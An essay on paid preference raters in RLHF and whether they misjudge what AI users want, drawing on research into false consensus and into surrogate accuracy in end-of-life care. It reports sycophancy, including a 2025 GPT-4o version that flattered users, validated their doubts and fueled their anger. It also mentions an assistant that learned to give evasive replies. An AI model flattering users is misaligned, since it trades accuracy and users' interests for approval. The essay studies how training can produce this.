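# Preference raters as surrogate judges of what AI users want

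## What preference raters are asked to judge, and on whose behalf

A preference rater is a person paid to say which of two or more answers from an AI assistant is better, or to score them. Companies train their assistants partly on these judgments, so a rater's taste, or guess at somebody else's taste, shapes how the assistant talks to everyone. Very often the rater did not write the question and will never use the answer. The rater is then in roughly the position of a daughter who tells a hospital what her unconscious father would have wanted. She is a surrogate, or proxy, meaning someone who decides or predicts on behalf of another. Researchers have measured how often surrogates guess right and in which direction they err. Their results matter to AI because of the suggestion that raters overestimate how much users want to hear they are right, and so teach assistants to flatter them.

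### How a comparison becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer when they compare several. OpenAI's researchers described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They took a language model that could continue a text and fine-tuned it on example answers that contractors had written. Then they had the model produce between four and nine answers to a prompt (the text a user types) and asked a contractor to rank them. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

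From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. If answers A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the assistant answers new prompts and the reward model scores each answer. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,144 customer prompts without human labels.

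So the target all along is the rater's choice. One rater's slips will mostly cancel against another's over tens of thousands of comparisons. An error that most raters share will not cancel: the reward model learns it as if it were what users want, and applies it to prompts that no rater ever read. (Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons directly, which changes nothing here.)

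### Raters who are not the users

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, for InstructGPT. Of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, 26,584 came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service outsiders use to send text to its models. The labelers wrote the other 6,623. So at least four in five prompts received a third-party rating, which is a judgment of an answer by someone who did not write the prompt and will not use the answer.

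OpenAI told its labelers to try to "infer the intent of the user" behind each prompt, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Its instructions for the final evaluations gave "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of helpfulness. The researchers warned in their paper that the labelers were not the people who had written the prompts, so a labeler who had only the prompt to go on might misread what the user meant. Labelers also could not see where an answer would appear. A customer might be a developer trying out a service for other people, and the researchers pointed out that the developer and those people can want different things. In that case, the labeler had to guess what people who hadn't written the prompt wanted. About 8% of the reward model's training prompts carry the tag "ambiguous".

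The available checks compared labelers with one another or with OpenAI's researchers, but not with the customers who typed the prompts. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. A reward model trained on some labelers' choices predicted the other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate some text, and in the test set only 3.9% asked for advice and 0.8% for a moral judgment. The labelers therefore had fairly few occasions to act on their beliefs about how much people want to be agreed with.

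To collect its early data, Anthropic had crowdworkers open a chat with a model and ask for help with any text-based task they liked, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. These are first-person ratings, because the person who asked for the answer also judged it. Anthropic gathered about 44,000 of these helpfulness comparisons with its first model, 52,000 with a version that used an early reward model to pick its best replies, and 22,000 with models already trained with RLHF.

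But these workers were users only in a limited sense. Someone who asks about mortgages to fill a paid hour has less at stake in the reply than someone who is about to sign one. The pool was also narrow, and at one stage about twenty people had produced about 80% of the data. Nor did workers always check the answers to their own questions. Bai and colleagues noticed that they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That sample came from a set that mixed requests for help with deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies, so the figure is a poor measure of how well an outsider can judge what one worker wants.

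### Three questions behind one click

Suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and asks what the assistant thinks of it. One answer admires the prose and suggests trimming a paragraph. The other tells the writer that the story really begins on page nine. A rater who has to pick the better answer could be settling any of these questions:

- Which answer do I like?
- Which answer would this user like?
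- Which answer is better for this user?

The click looks the same in the data whichever question the rater had in mind.

The admiring answer contains more validation, meaning endorsement of the user's view, work, feelings or conduct. Validation is not a fault in itself, since the chapter may be good. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In a statement that the blogger lennxa reposted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI described a 2025 version of GPT-4o that tried to please people not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts and fueling their anger.

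Asking raters which answer a particular user would like corresponds to what medical ethics calls substituted judgment, the standard that a surrogate should choose what the other person would have chosen. The question has a right answer, at least in principle, because one can ask the user. Surrogate accuracy is the share of cases in which the surrogate's prediction matches the other person's answer.

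The suggestion that raters overestimate how much people want validation applies only if the raters were trying to predict what users want, and that has to be established first. A rater who picks the admiring answer because she would enjoy receiving it hasn't misjudged users, though the assistant may still learn to flatter. Another rater may pick the blunt answer for the novelist's own good, knowing that the novelist will hate it.

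In practice a rater can slide from one question to another without noticing. Social projection is the use of one's own preferences to estimate another person's, and a rater who does this works out what the user would like by consulting her own likes. (Writers often call this "projection bias", but economists use that term for something else: overestimating how far one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.)

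OpenAI's evaluation sheet in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. Where two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers had to ask which was more likely to hurt an end user. For borderline cases, the guiding principle was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help with the task. Read literally, that comes close to an instruction to assume that users share the labeler's preferences. This may be a sensible shortcut if labelers and users have similar tastes, but the labelers had no way of finding out whether they did.

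### Whether a rater can be wrong about users

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three conceptions of the standing a rater's verdict has, which Coyne finds mixed together in the technical literature. On the extension model, raters extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to look at, and the designers can overrule any verdict they dislike. On the evidence model, a verdict is independent evidence about something, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. On the authority model, raters resemble a small legislature drawn from the public, and their verdict counts because of whom they represent, even where no correct answer exists.

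These conceptions differ in what counts as a rater's mistake. On the extension model, designers can test raters against their own "gold-standard" labels, but passing shows that a rater can predict the company's judgments. On the authority model, the rater's verdict has no outside standard to match, and Coyne asks only that it be a reasonable view of the value in question. Asking how accurate raters are about users makes sense only on the evidence model, where raters predict something outside both the company and their own will.

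Even the evidence model has to be extended to cover the novelist. Coyne says raters can supply evidence about facts or about the beliefs or preferences of a community, and what one writer wants to hear about one chapter is neither. The model can still apply, because what she wants doesn't depend on the designers or the rater, but it needs a different test. Coyne advises against using agreement between raters as a check on a community's preferences, since people in a community differ and good raters should reflect that. Agreement is no better a check for a single user. Five raters can agree and all be wrong about what the novelist wants, so the obvious check is to ask her.

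Coyne has good grounds for classing InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, since they had written the instructions and answered the labelers' questions about hard cases. He classes Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence, because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of crowds. But the InstructGPT label is arguably too simple. Coyne allows that designers may prefer raters to track something other than the designers' own judgments, and OpenAI's instruction to infer the user's intent seems to express that preference. If so, choosing labelers who agreed with researchers about rankings was questionable, since such people may or may not be good at judging what customers want.

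Anthropic's crowdworkers rate replies to their own requests, so when they say which reply they prefer, they aren't predicting what someone else would prefer. They can still be wrong about whether a reply is true.

Raters may well be unsure which job they are doing. A rater told to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of those words or the community's. Coyne conjectures that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but he leaves open whether similar confusion contributes to sycophancy.

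### What strangers' ratings still do

Companies still use third-party raters, though no longer exclusively. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes learning from human preferences as the de facto method for aligning a language model after its initial training, and according to *DxHF* (2025), the most common way to collect those preferences is still to have annotators pick one of two texts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write that the labels usually come from professional annotators and that the major companies employ full-time teams of them. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) still had a section on crowd workers.

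Language models can also serve as judges, comparing or scoring answers in place of a person. An early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model applied written principles to answers. Anthropic did this partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and its assistant had learned to be evasive. A model judge can pick the better answer or, as *S-GRec* (2026) notes, score an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Companies also combine human and model judgments. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic trained that model with both human and AI feedback, but does not give the proportions.

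A model judge still depends on human guesses about what users want. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that judges need preference annotations for their own training. According to *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which covers judges of images as well as text, training data usually comes from large collections of human preferences or from closed models such as GPT and Claude, which themselves rely heavily on human annotation. Where those annotations came from third parties, the judge has learned secondhand what people other than the user consider a good answer.

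Checks on judges can have the same limitation. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports spending $270 on crowdworkers to test a model judge. The judge correlated with a worker about as well as two workers correlated with each other, which the paper treats as reassuring. This is a reasonable check on whether the judge resembles an outside rater, but it doesn't test whether the judge or the rater resembles the user.

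Ratings from users themselves are not automatically safer than ratings from surrogates. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals the company uses to train its models, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. OpenAI added the clicks as an extra reward signal in its update of April 25, 2025. It later conceded, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes in that update had weakened a primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

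Cai and Li call users the best experts on answers to their own prompts, but nobody pays users to be careful. Their remedy is to take the two answers from two models of unequal strength and watch how often each user picks the stronger one. In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer that answer and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for full care. If 70% of people prefer the stronger model's answers, an attentive user should pick them 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. The method then drops the users with low $\eta$. The trouble is that someone who reads closely and simply likes the weaker model's manner half the time gets the same estimate as someone clicking at random. The filter measures care by closeness to the average person's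 taste, which means it can throw away some of the individual preferences that made users worth asking.

Even research on users' feedback sometimes relies on people other than the users to judge a model's answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used human annotators, who read a user's complaint about an answer and the model's second attempt, then judged whether the second attempt had addressed the complaint. Their task was easier than that of OpenAI's labelers in 2022, because the user had already said what was wrong.

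## Theories of how people guess another person's preferences

A rater who sees only a stranger's prompt can guess what the stranger wants from her own tastes or from her beliefs about people who use AI assistants. Most psychological accounts of how people guess at other minds describe some mixture of the two, but they differ on the proportions and on whether relying on one's own tastes is a mistake. The proportions matter for the suggestion that raters overestimate users' wish for validation, because a rater's tastes and her beliefs about users can lead to opposite guesses.

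### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice, and asked what share of their peers would choose each option. In one story, a crew secretly films the reader praising a supermarket, then asks her to sign a release so the store can use the footage in a commercial. Students who said they would sign guessed that 76% of their peers would too, while those who said they would refuse guessed that 57% would sign. All four stories produced a gap in this direction, averaging about 17 points.

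In describing the false consensus effect, Ross and colleagues claimed that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice think it is. This is a weaker claim than saying that people overestimate how many others agree with them, which is how many people describe the effect and how Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári define it in their textbook chapter, *False Consensus Effect*. Under the weaker claim, both groups can be wrong in the same direction, and a majority can underestimate its own size. When students chose between writing term papers alone or in teams, 80% preferred to write alone but guessed that only 67% would. The 20% who preferred teams guessed that 54% would prefer them.

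A rater who likes candid answers can show false consensus and still believe that most users want flattery, as long as she believes it less strongly than a rater who likes flattery does.

The size of the effect also depends on the topic. In another study, 80 students chose which of two categories described them on each of 34 usable items, then estimated the percentage of college students in each category. On 32 items, students in a category estimated it to be more common than other students did, but only 11 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. On the five items about personal preferences, which are the closest to a rater's task, the average difference was about 6 percentage points. Students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5% of students preferred brown, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4% did. Men and women gave almost the same estimate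 of how many students were men, presumably because they could see the proportion around them.

Ross and colleagues worried that the gap might appear only because the questions were hypothetical, so they also asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. When the board read "Repent", 20 of 40 students agreed. Those who agreed guessed that 63.5% of students would, while those who refused guessed 23%. Students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had agreed than about that of someone who had refused. A rater who dislikes reassurance may similarly think that anyone who wants it is insecure.

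Ross and colleagues suggested several reasons why people project, some of them innocent. We spend our time with people who resemble us, so the people we think of are a skewed sample. Our own choice also comes to mind more easily than its opposite. And a question usually leaves out details, and the details we imagine affect both our own choice and our guess about everybody else's. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports experiments on this last cause. A general version of a question produced a larger effect than a specific version, and people who had been led to interpret the options in the same way tended to choose alike.

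This seems to fit AI raters well. Suppose a prompt consists of a pasted chapter and the word "thoughts?". A rater who pictures a nervous beginner may favor a gentle answer, both for the writer and for herself in that position. Another who pictures a professional on a deadline may favor a blunt one. Their ratings would look as if each rater were projecting her own tastes, but the two might agree entirely if they pictured the same writer.

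### When it makes sense to consult yourself

When people treat their own behavior as a sign of how common that behavior is, researchers label the inference a false consensus effect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a person's own preference is a sample of one from the population, which is still evidence. The correlation between how common something is and what one person does works in both directions, so one person's behavior tells you something about how common it is. Dawes (1999) later complained that even some professors of psychology fail to see this. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his objection with an urn of unknown contents. Someone who draws a blue chip should raise their estimate of the share of blue chips, and someone who draws a white chip should lower theirs. Their estimates then differ, but neither person has reasoned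 badly.

One can work out how large a gap the objection would excuse. Assume that you begin by thinking every possible share equally likely, and that you have already seen $k$ other people choose. Your own choice then moves your estimate, and the difference between two people who saw the same $k$ others but chose differently themselves should be

$$\text{justified gap} = \frac{1}{k+3}$$

With no other information, someone who would sign the release should estimate that two-thirds of people would, and someone who would refuse should estimate one-third. Ross and colleagues found a gap of 17 points, about half of this 33-point gap and roughly what the formula gives for two people who have each watched three others choose. Stanford students surely knew more than that about one another, though perhaps not about how their peers would react to a hidden film crew. Dawes reexamined the 1977 data and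 concluded that the students had been right to consider their own choices common.

His argument treats a person's own preferences as a sample from the population she is guessing about, so it assumes that she belongs to that population. This assumption is easy to grant for students but harder to grant for raters. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT were contractors chosen partly for agreeing with the company's researchers, so their tastes could reveal customers' tastes only to the extent that labelers and customers were alike.

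*Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) examined the standard assumption that people predict others badly because they rely too heavily on their own attitudes. Krueger and Clement cite Hoch for the argument that projecting tends to make people more accurate, because most people are in the majority more often than not. Suppose 70% of moviegoers like each of two actors, 30% like each of two others, and these tastes are independent. Krueger and Clement calculate that a moviegoer's own likes and dislikes correlate positively with the actors' popularity 65% of the time and negatively only 8% of the time. Someone who assumes that others share her tastes will therefore usually do better than chance. Accuracy also depends on whose preferences people are predicting. In Hoch's data, predicted and actual preferences correlated at 0.51 for spouses and at 0.08 for the average American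 consumer.

An anonymous customer is much more like the average consumer than like a spouse, so the low figure is more relevant to raters. That figure does not show whether people relied too much or too little on their own preferences.

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project their own answers onto others more than the statistics warrant. They had 122 undergraduates agree or disagree with 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, then estimate what percentage of people would agree with each. For each student, they calculated the correlation between agreeing with a statement and the amount by which the student's estimate exceeded the true percentage. People who use their own answers only as much as the statistics warrant should show no positive correlation. The average was 0.16, which is small but reliably above zero. The bias persisted when the researchers explained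 it to students beforehand and when they showed them the true percentage after each estimate. In another experiment, students still relied on their own answer after seeing 20 randomly chosen people answer unanimously. With that much information, the formula above justifies a gap of about 4 points between the estimates of students who agreed with the 20 people and those who disagreed.

So some projection is sound, but people project too much when they estimate what the general public prefers. Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this. More than 70% of marketers project their own preferences onto consumers, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*.

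### Starting from oneself and adjusting

Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), proposed that people guess another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps. If they stop at the first answer that seems plausible, their guess will usually be too close to their own view.

Their experiments fit this account. Participants took longer to say that another person's perception would differ from their own than to say it would be similar, as expected if judging that it differs takes extra steps. Time pressure made their judgments more egocentric, and a reward for accuracy made them less so. Participants who were more willing to accept an early plausible answer also made more egocentric judgments.

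A rater who hurries through a queue of comparisons should therefore judge more by her own taste. Whether she then chooses validating answers more often depends on that taste. If she likes blunt answers, hurrying would make her choose more of those.

Van Boven and colleagues divide the process differently, proposing that people first imagine how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then correct for how that person differs from them. A rater can therefore make a mistake that has nothing to do with taste, because she can know that the novelist resembles her and still fail to imagine what it is like to have written the novel.

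Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, found that buyers and sellers make this kind of mistake. Owning something makes people value it more, and non-owners who deal with them fail to appreciate this. If authors feel about manuscripts as owners feel about possessions, a rater seeing the chapter for the first time may underestimate how much the author wants to hear that it is good, and so supply too little validation. This is an extrapolation from trading to feedback.

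Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a psychology of surrogate decision-making*, asked whether people who make decisions for others accurately predict what the recipient wants or apply an incomplete or distorted version of the process they use for their own decisions. They reviewed the research and found no model that covered every kind of surrogate decision, so they proposed a framework for assessing such decisions and a general theory to explain them.

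Tunney and Ziegler's *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, also from 2015, reports evidence against the simplest version of anchoring. Younger adults who did not know each other well could predict each other's wishes, and their predictions remained accurate after a statistical adjustment for their own preferences. Tunney and Ziegler conclude that people take the other person's perspective rather than just starting from their own preferences and adjusting. But someone who knows what young adults generally want could arguably make decent predictions about a stranger without imagining that stranger.

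### People in general and the person at the next table

That kind of general knowledge matters more when the other person seems less familiar. Three studies that manipulated similarity support the view that people project more and stereotype less when they initially see someone as similar to themselves. This suggests that a rater who sees users as similar to herself will rely more on her own taste, while one who sees them as different will rely more on her beliefs about that kind of person.

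People's guesses also depend on how vivid the other person is to them. Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, recruited 159 University of Chicago students in a dining hall and asked them to choose between a sure sum and a coin flip. In one version, the coin flip paid \$10,000 or nothing, and the sure sum ranged from \$2,000 to \$8,000. Some students also predicted what most other students in the United States would choose, while others predicted the choice of most other students on their own campus or of the person sitting closest, whom they had to look at for a second without speaking.

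Students predicted that people in general would take more risks than the students themselves would. This difference disappeared when they predicted the choices of a person sitting nearby. The same pattern appeared among 141 students at Ohio State University, even though they could win \$50 for perfectly accurate predictions.

One might suspect that the students had a stereotype of Americans as adventurous. Hsee and Weber considered this and rejected it, because the gap was just as large for students on the same campus as for students across the country. They argued that people's attitudes to risk come from feelings such as dread, and that it is hard to attribute feelings to an abstraction. A prediction about an abstract person therefore drifts towards risk neutrality, the attitude of someone who has no particular feelings about risk. They wrote this as

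$$\text{predicted preference} = w \times \text{own preference} + (1-w) \times \text{neutral point}$$

where $w$ is the weight that a person gives to her own preference. The weight is smaller for an abstract target than for a vivid one. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk* reports four further studies with a compatible result: people predicted that others' choices would lie closer to neutral than they really did, both where others were cautious and where they sought risk.

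Looking at a neighbor for a second removed the average difference between these students' own choices and their predictions, but that does not mean they predicted individual neighbors' choices accurately. A strong correlation between people's own choices and their predictions also does not show that they project heavily. In Hsee and Weber's equation, the neutral point is the same for everybody, so predictions can track people's own preferences closely even when $w$ is small. Estimating $w$ requires the slope, which is how much a prediction changes when the predictor's own preference changes by one unit.

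Raters usually think of the user behind a prompt more as an abstract group, like "most other students", than as a specific person, like the student at the next table. A prompt with personal details, such as a name, a sick dog and a deadline, may be an exception.

### A simple model of a rater's guess

These accounts suggest a small model. Let $d$ be how much a person prefers a validating answer to a candid one, so that zero means indifference and a negative number means a preference for candor. The rater has her own value of $d$ and also assumes some value for users in general. Her guess about this user is

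$$\text{guess} = w \times d_{\text{rater}} + (1-w) \times d_{\text{assumed}}$$

and the chance that she picks the validating answer is

$$P(\text{validating}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{guess}}}$$

The first formula has the same form as Hsee and Weber's, but it replaces neutrality with a belief about users. Their experiments don't support this different hypothesis, since they found that the stereotype they tested explained nothing. The second formula is the one that reward models use, with the guess in place of the difference in scores.

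Take a rater and a user who both prefer candor, each with $d = -0.5$. Given the choice, the user would pick the validating answer about 38% of the time. The rater, however, assumes that users in general like validation, at +1.0. If she gives her own taste a weight of 0.4, her guess is $0.4 \times (-0.5) + 0.6 \times 1.0 = +0.4$. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the weight can matter:

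| Weight on the rater's own taste | Guess about the user | Chance of picking the validating answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 0.4 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |

In this example, the rater would do best to ignore her beliefs about users and choose what she likes. Her stereotype of users is mistaken, so the more she projects her own preferences onto them, the closer her choices come to theirs.

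The error is milder if the rater's guess drifts towards indifference, as Hsee and Weber's account would suggest, rather than towards the stereotype. With a weight of 0.4, her guess is −0.2, and she picks validation 45% of the time. That is more often than the user would, but she still favors the candid answer. She would have to believe that users want validation to favor it herself, because drifting towards zero can't reverse a preference for candor.

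The error in her guess has two parts:

$$\text{guess} - d_{\text{user}} = w\,(d_{\text{rater}} - d_{\text{user}}) + (1-w)\,(d_{\text{assumed}} - d_{\text{user}})$$

One part of the error comes from the difference between the rater and the user, and the other from a wrong belief about users. In the example above, the rater and the user had the same taste, so all of the error came from the belief. The error can also come entirely from the difference in taste. Suppose a hard-nosed rater at −1.5 judges answers for a user at +0.5, and correctly assumes that users are at +0.5. With a weight of 0.4 on her own taste, her guess is −0.3, and she picks the validating answer 43% of the time, while the user would pick it 62% of the time. Here projection produces too little validation, and more projection would reduce it further.

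If raters project their own preferences, whether this leads to flattering assistants depends on what the raters like. The suggestion that raters overestimate how much users want validation is a claim about $d_{\text{assumed}}$, and it also requires that raters give that belief enough weight to affect their ratings.

The model leaves out a good deal, including raters who ignore what the user wants and pick what would be good for the user instead. It also treats the assumed value as fixed, though a user who writes "be brutal" has presumably changed it. But it is enough to show what happens when a company collects more ratings.

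### What more raters can and cannot fix

Averaging many people's guesses can work well. A researcher writing on the blog Data Colada asked people how common various grocery purchases were. Individuals made large errors and showed false consensus. For example, those who hadn't bought detergent tended to think others hadn't either. But the average estimates correlated with the truth at 0.95, because the biases of buyers and non-buyers largely cancelled out.

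The same should happen to projection among raters with varied tastes. If half of them like more validation than users do and half like less, by similar amounts, their errors will roughly offset one another. What remains is the difference between the average rater and the average user, which can be large if the raters are few or alike. A mistaken belief that all raters share doesn't cancel at all. (A correlation of 0.95 wouldn't reveal such an error anyway. If everybody overestimated every purchase by ten points, the correlation would be just as high.)

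In the earlier example, each rater picks the validating answer 60% of the time, while users would pick it 38% of the time. If 25 raters judge the same pair independently and the majority decides, the validating answer wins about 84% of the time. With 101 raters, it wins about 98% of the time. Adding raters reduces the noise but makes the company more confident in a wrong answer.

A reward model can learn the same thing without a vote. To reproduce a 60% rate, it has to score the validating answer about 0.4 points above the candid one. Trained on users' own choices, it would have scored the validating answer 0.5 points below the candid one. The last stage of training favors answers with higher scores, so which answer scores higher matters more than the percentages might suggest. With a weight of 0.8, the candid answer would still have scored higher, but only by 0.2 points, and some other attractive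 feature of the validating answer could more easily outweigh that lead.

When raters pick validating responses, their clicks alone do not show whether they think users want validation or like it themselves. Telling raters what users want could correct a mistaken belief about users, but it would do little about raters who never think about users. A company might have to ask those raters a different question or replace them. To find out which problem it has, the company would have to ask raters what they would like for themselves and what they think the user would like, and then ask the user what they would like.

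## Studies of patients and the relatives who decide for them

Researchers who study end-of-life care have made this kind of comparison with thousands of patients and their families. The results matter to hospitals because doctors usually turn to a relative when a patient can no longer decide. In the United States, that relative is supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment, while British rules combine the patient's wishes and best interests.

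### How researchers test a relative

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate's guess was right, so they recruit people who can still speak for themselves, describe to them illnesses they might one day have, and ask which treatments they would want. A surrogate separately tries to predict the patient's answers to the same questions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reproduces a typical question. The patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped.

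A year earlier, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, had pooled 16 studies that put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, for a total of 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive, so the average mostly measures how well relatives predict life-or-death choices.

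Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would assign. The pooled studies also did not show that surrogates were more accurate when they had already discussed treatment with the patient.

Studies disagree about whether discussing end-of-life care helps surrogates predict what patients want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) tabulates many of them. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the two had discussed end-of-life care in detail. *Spouses’ Effectiveness as End-of-Life Health Care Surrogates* (Moorman and Carr, 2008) covered 2,750 couples. Spouses who had discussed their partner's wishes were less likely to be unsure of them, but no kind of planning was associated with fewer wrong predictions. Both studies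 compare families who had talked with families who hadn't, and these families probably differ in other ways.

Clayton and colleagues focused on people with dementia, who may well need a surrogate at some point. Across the studies that reported a percentage of agreement, the median was 71%, with quartiles of 64% and 75%. Agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, though the 100% came from an experiment with only 14 pairs, among surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. The median is close to the earlier 68%, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Clayton and colleagues included work from the 1990s onwards and the two reviews probably share several studies.

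Accuracy also varies widely between scenarios. Sulmasy's surrogates were right between 37% and 73% of the time, depending on the scenario. In Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, surrogates were 71% accurate about severe dementia and 36% about stroke, although they knew the patients equally well. *I Wish I Knew*, which draws on answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over in 2019 and 2020, reports that between 35% and 81% of answers about a partner's wishes were correct, depending on the question.

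### How ignorance can score 68%

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave each answer. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart. Their surrogates know nothing about them as individuals. They do know that about 80% of people want CPR, so each surrogate says "yes" with a probability of 80%, whoever the patient is. On average, the results would look like this:

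| | Surrogate predicts yes | Surrogate predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| Patient wants CPR | 64 | 16 |
| Patient refuses CPR | 16 | 4 |

The surrogates agree with the patients in 64 + 4 = 68 cases. These numbers are invented to match the review's average, so the real surrogates may not have been guessing, but surrogates could reach 68% agreement while knowing nothing about the individual patient. A surrogate who said "yes" every time would do better, at 80%. The surrogates in the example do the most harm to the 20 patients who refuse CPR, since 16 of them would get it anyway.

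Researchers correct for chance with a statistic called kappa. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The surrogates in the table have a kappa of zero. If they had agreed with the patients in 84 cases, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

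*Substituted judgment* (1991) describes a real case. Its researchers asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want CPR in their current health and if they had progressive dementia, and most said yes to both. Close relatives and physicians predicted these answers with between 59% and 88% agreement, yet kappa was never above 0.3. Where agreement was 88%, a kappa that low means that chance alone would have produced agreement of at least 83%. (Kappa has its own weakness. When nearly everybody wants the same thing, a handful of disagreements pulls it down sharply, so a low value doesn't prove that surrogates know nothing.)

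In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a crude rule based on what most Americans want. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same relatively easy scenarios.

Measuring how often raters agree with users has the same problem. If one of two answers is garbled or plainly wrong, the rater and the user will both pick the other one, even if the rater knows nothing about the user. Raters would therefore look perceptive on a set full of such pairs. To learn whether raters know which users want validation, one would have to look at pairs on which users disagree and count how often raters correctly side with the minority.

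### Which way relatives err

Moorman and Carr distinguished errors of overtreatment, where a spouse wrongly thinks the patient would want treatment, from errors of undertreatment, and counted unsure answers separately. Across their scenarios, spouses were wrong in 12% to 22% of cases and unsure in another 11% to 16%. Preference ratings are usually forced choices, and a forced choice here would have turned the unsure answers into guesses, some right and some wrong.

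In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) report from earlier research that surrogates tend to err by predicting that patients want treatment. This makes them more accurate about patients who do want it and less accurate about those who don't.

Relatives can also misjudge how strongly a patient feels. In Whitlatch's 2009 study, listed in Clayton and colleagues' table, 267 people rated how important various values were to a relative with cognitive impairment. They generally knew which values mattered but significantly underestimated how much on 16 of 24 items. If preference raters made the same mistake about validation, they would know that a novelist likes to hear her chapter is good but underestimate how much she cares about hearing it. The error that supposedly teaches assistants to flatter is the opposite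 one, overestimating how much users want validation. However, the study wasn't about praise, and people looking after someone with dementia are in an unusual position.

### Whose wishes the predictions resemble

Relatives may misjudge what a patient wants because they project their own wishes onto the patient. Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than patients' preferences did, and two other research teams reported the same in 2005.

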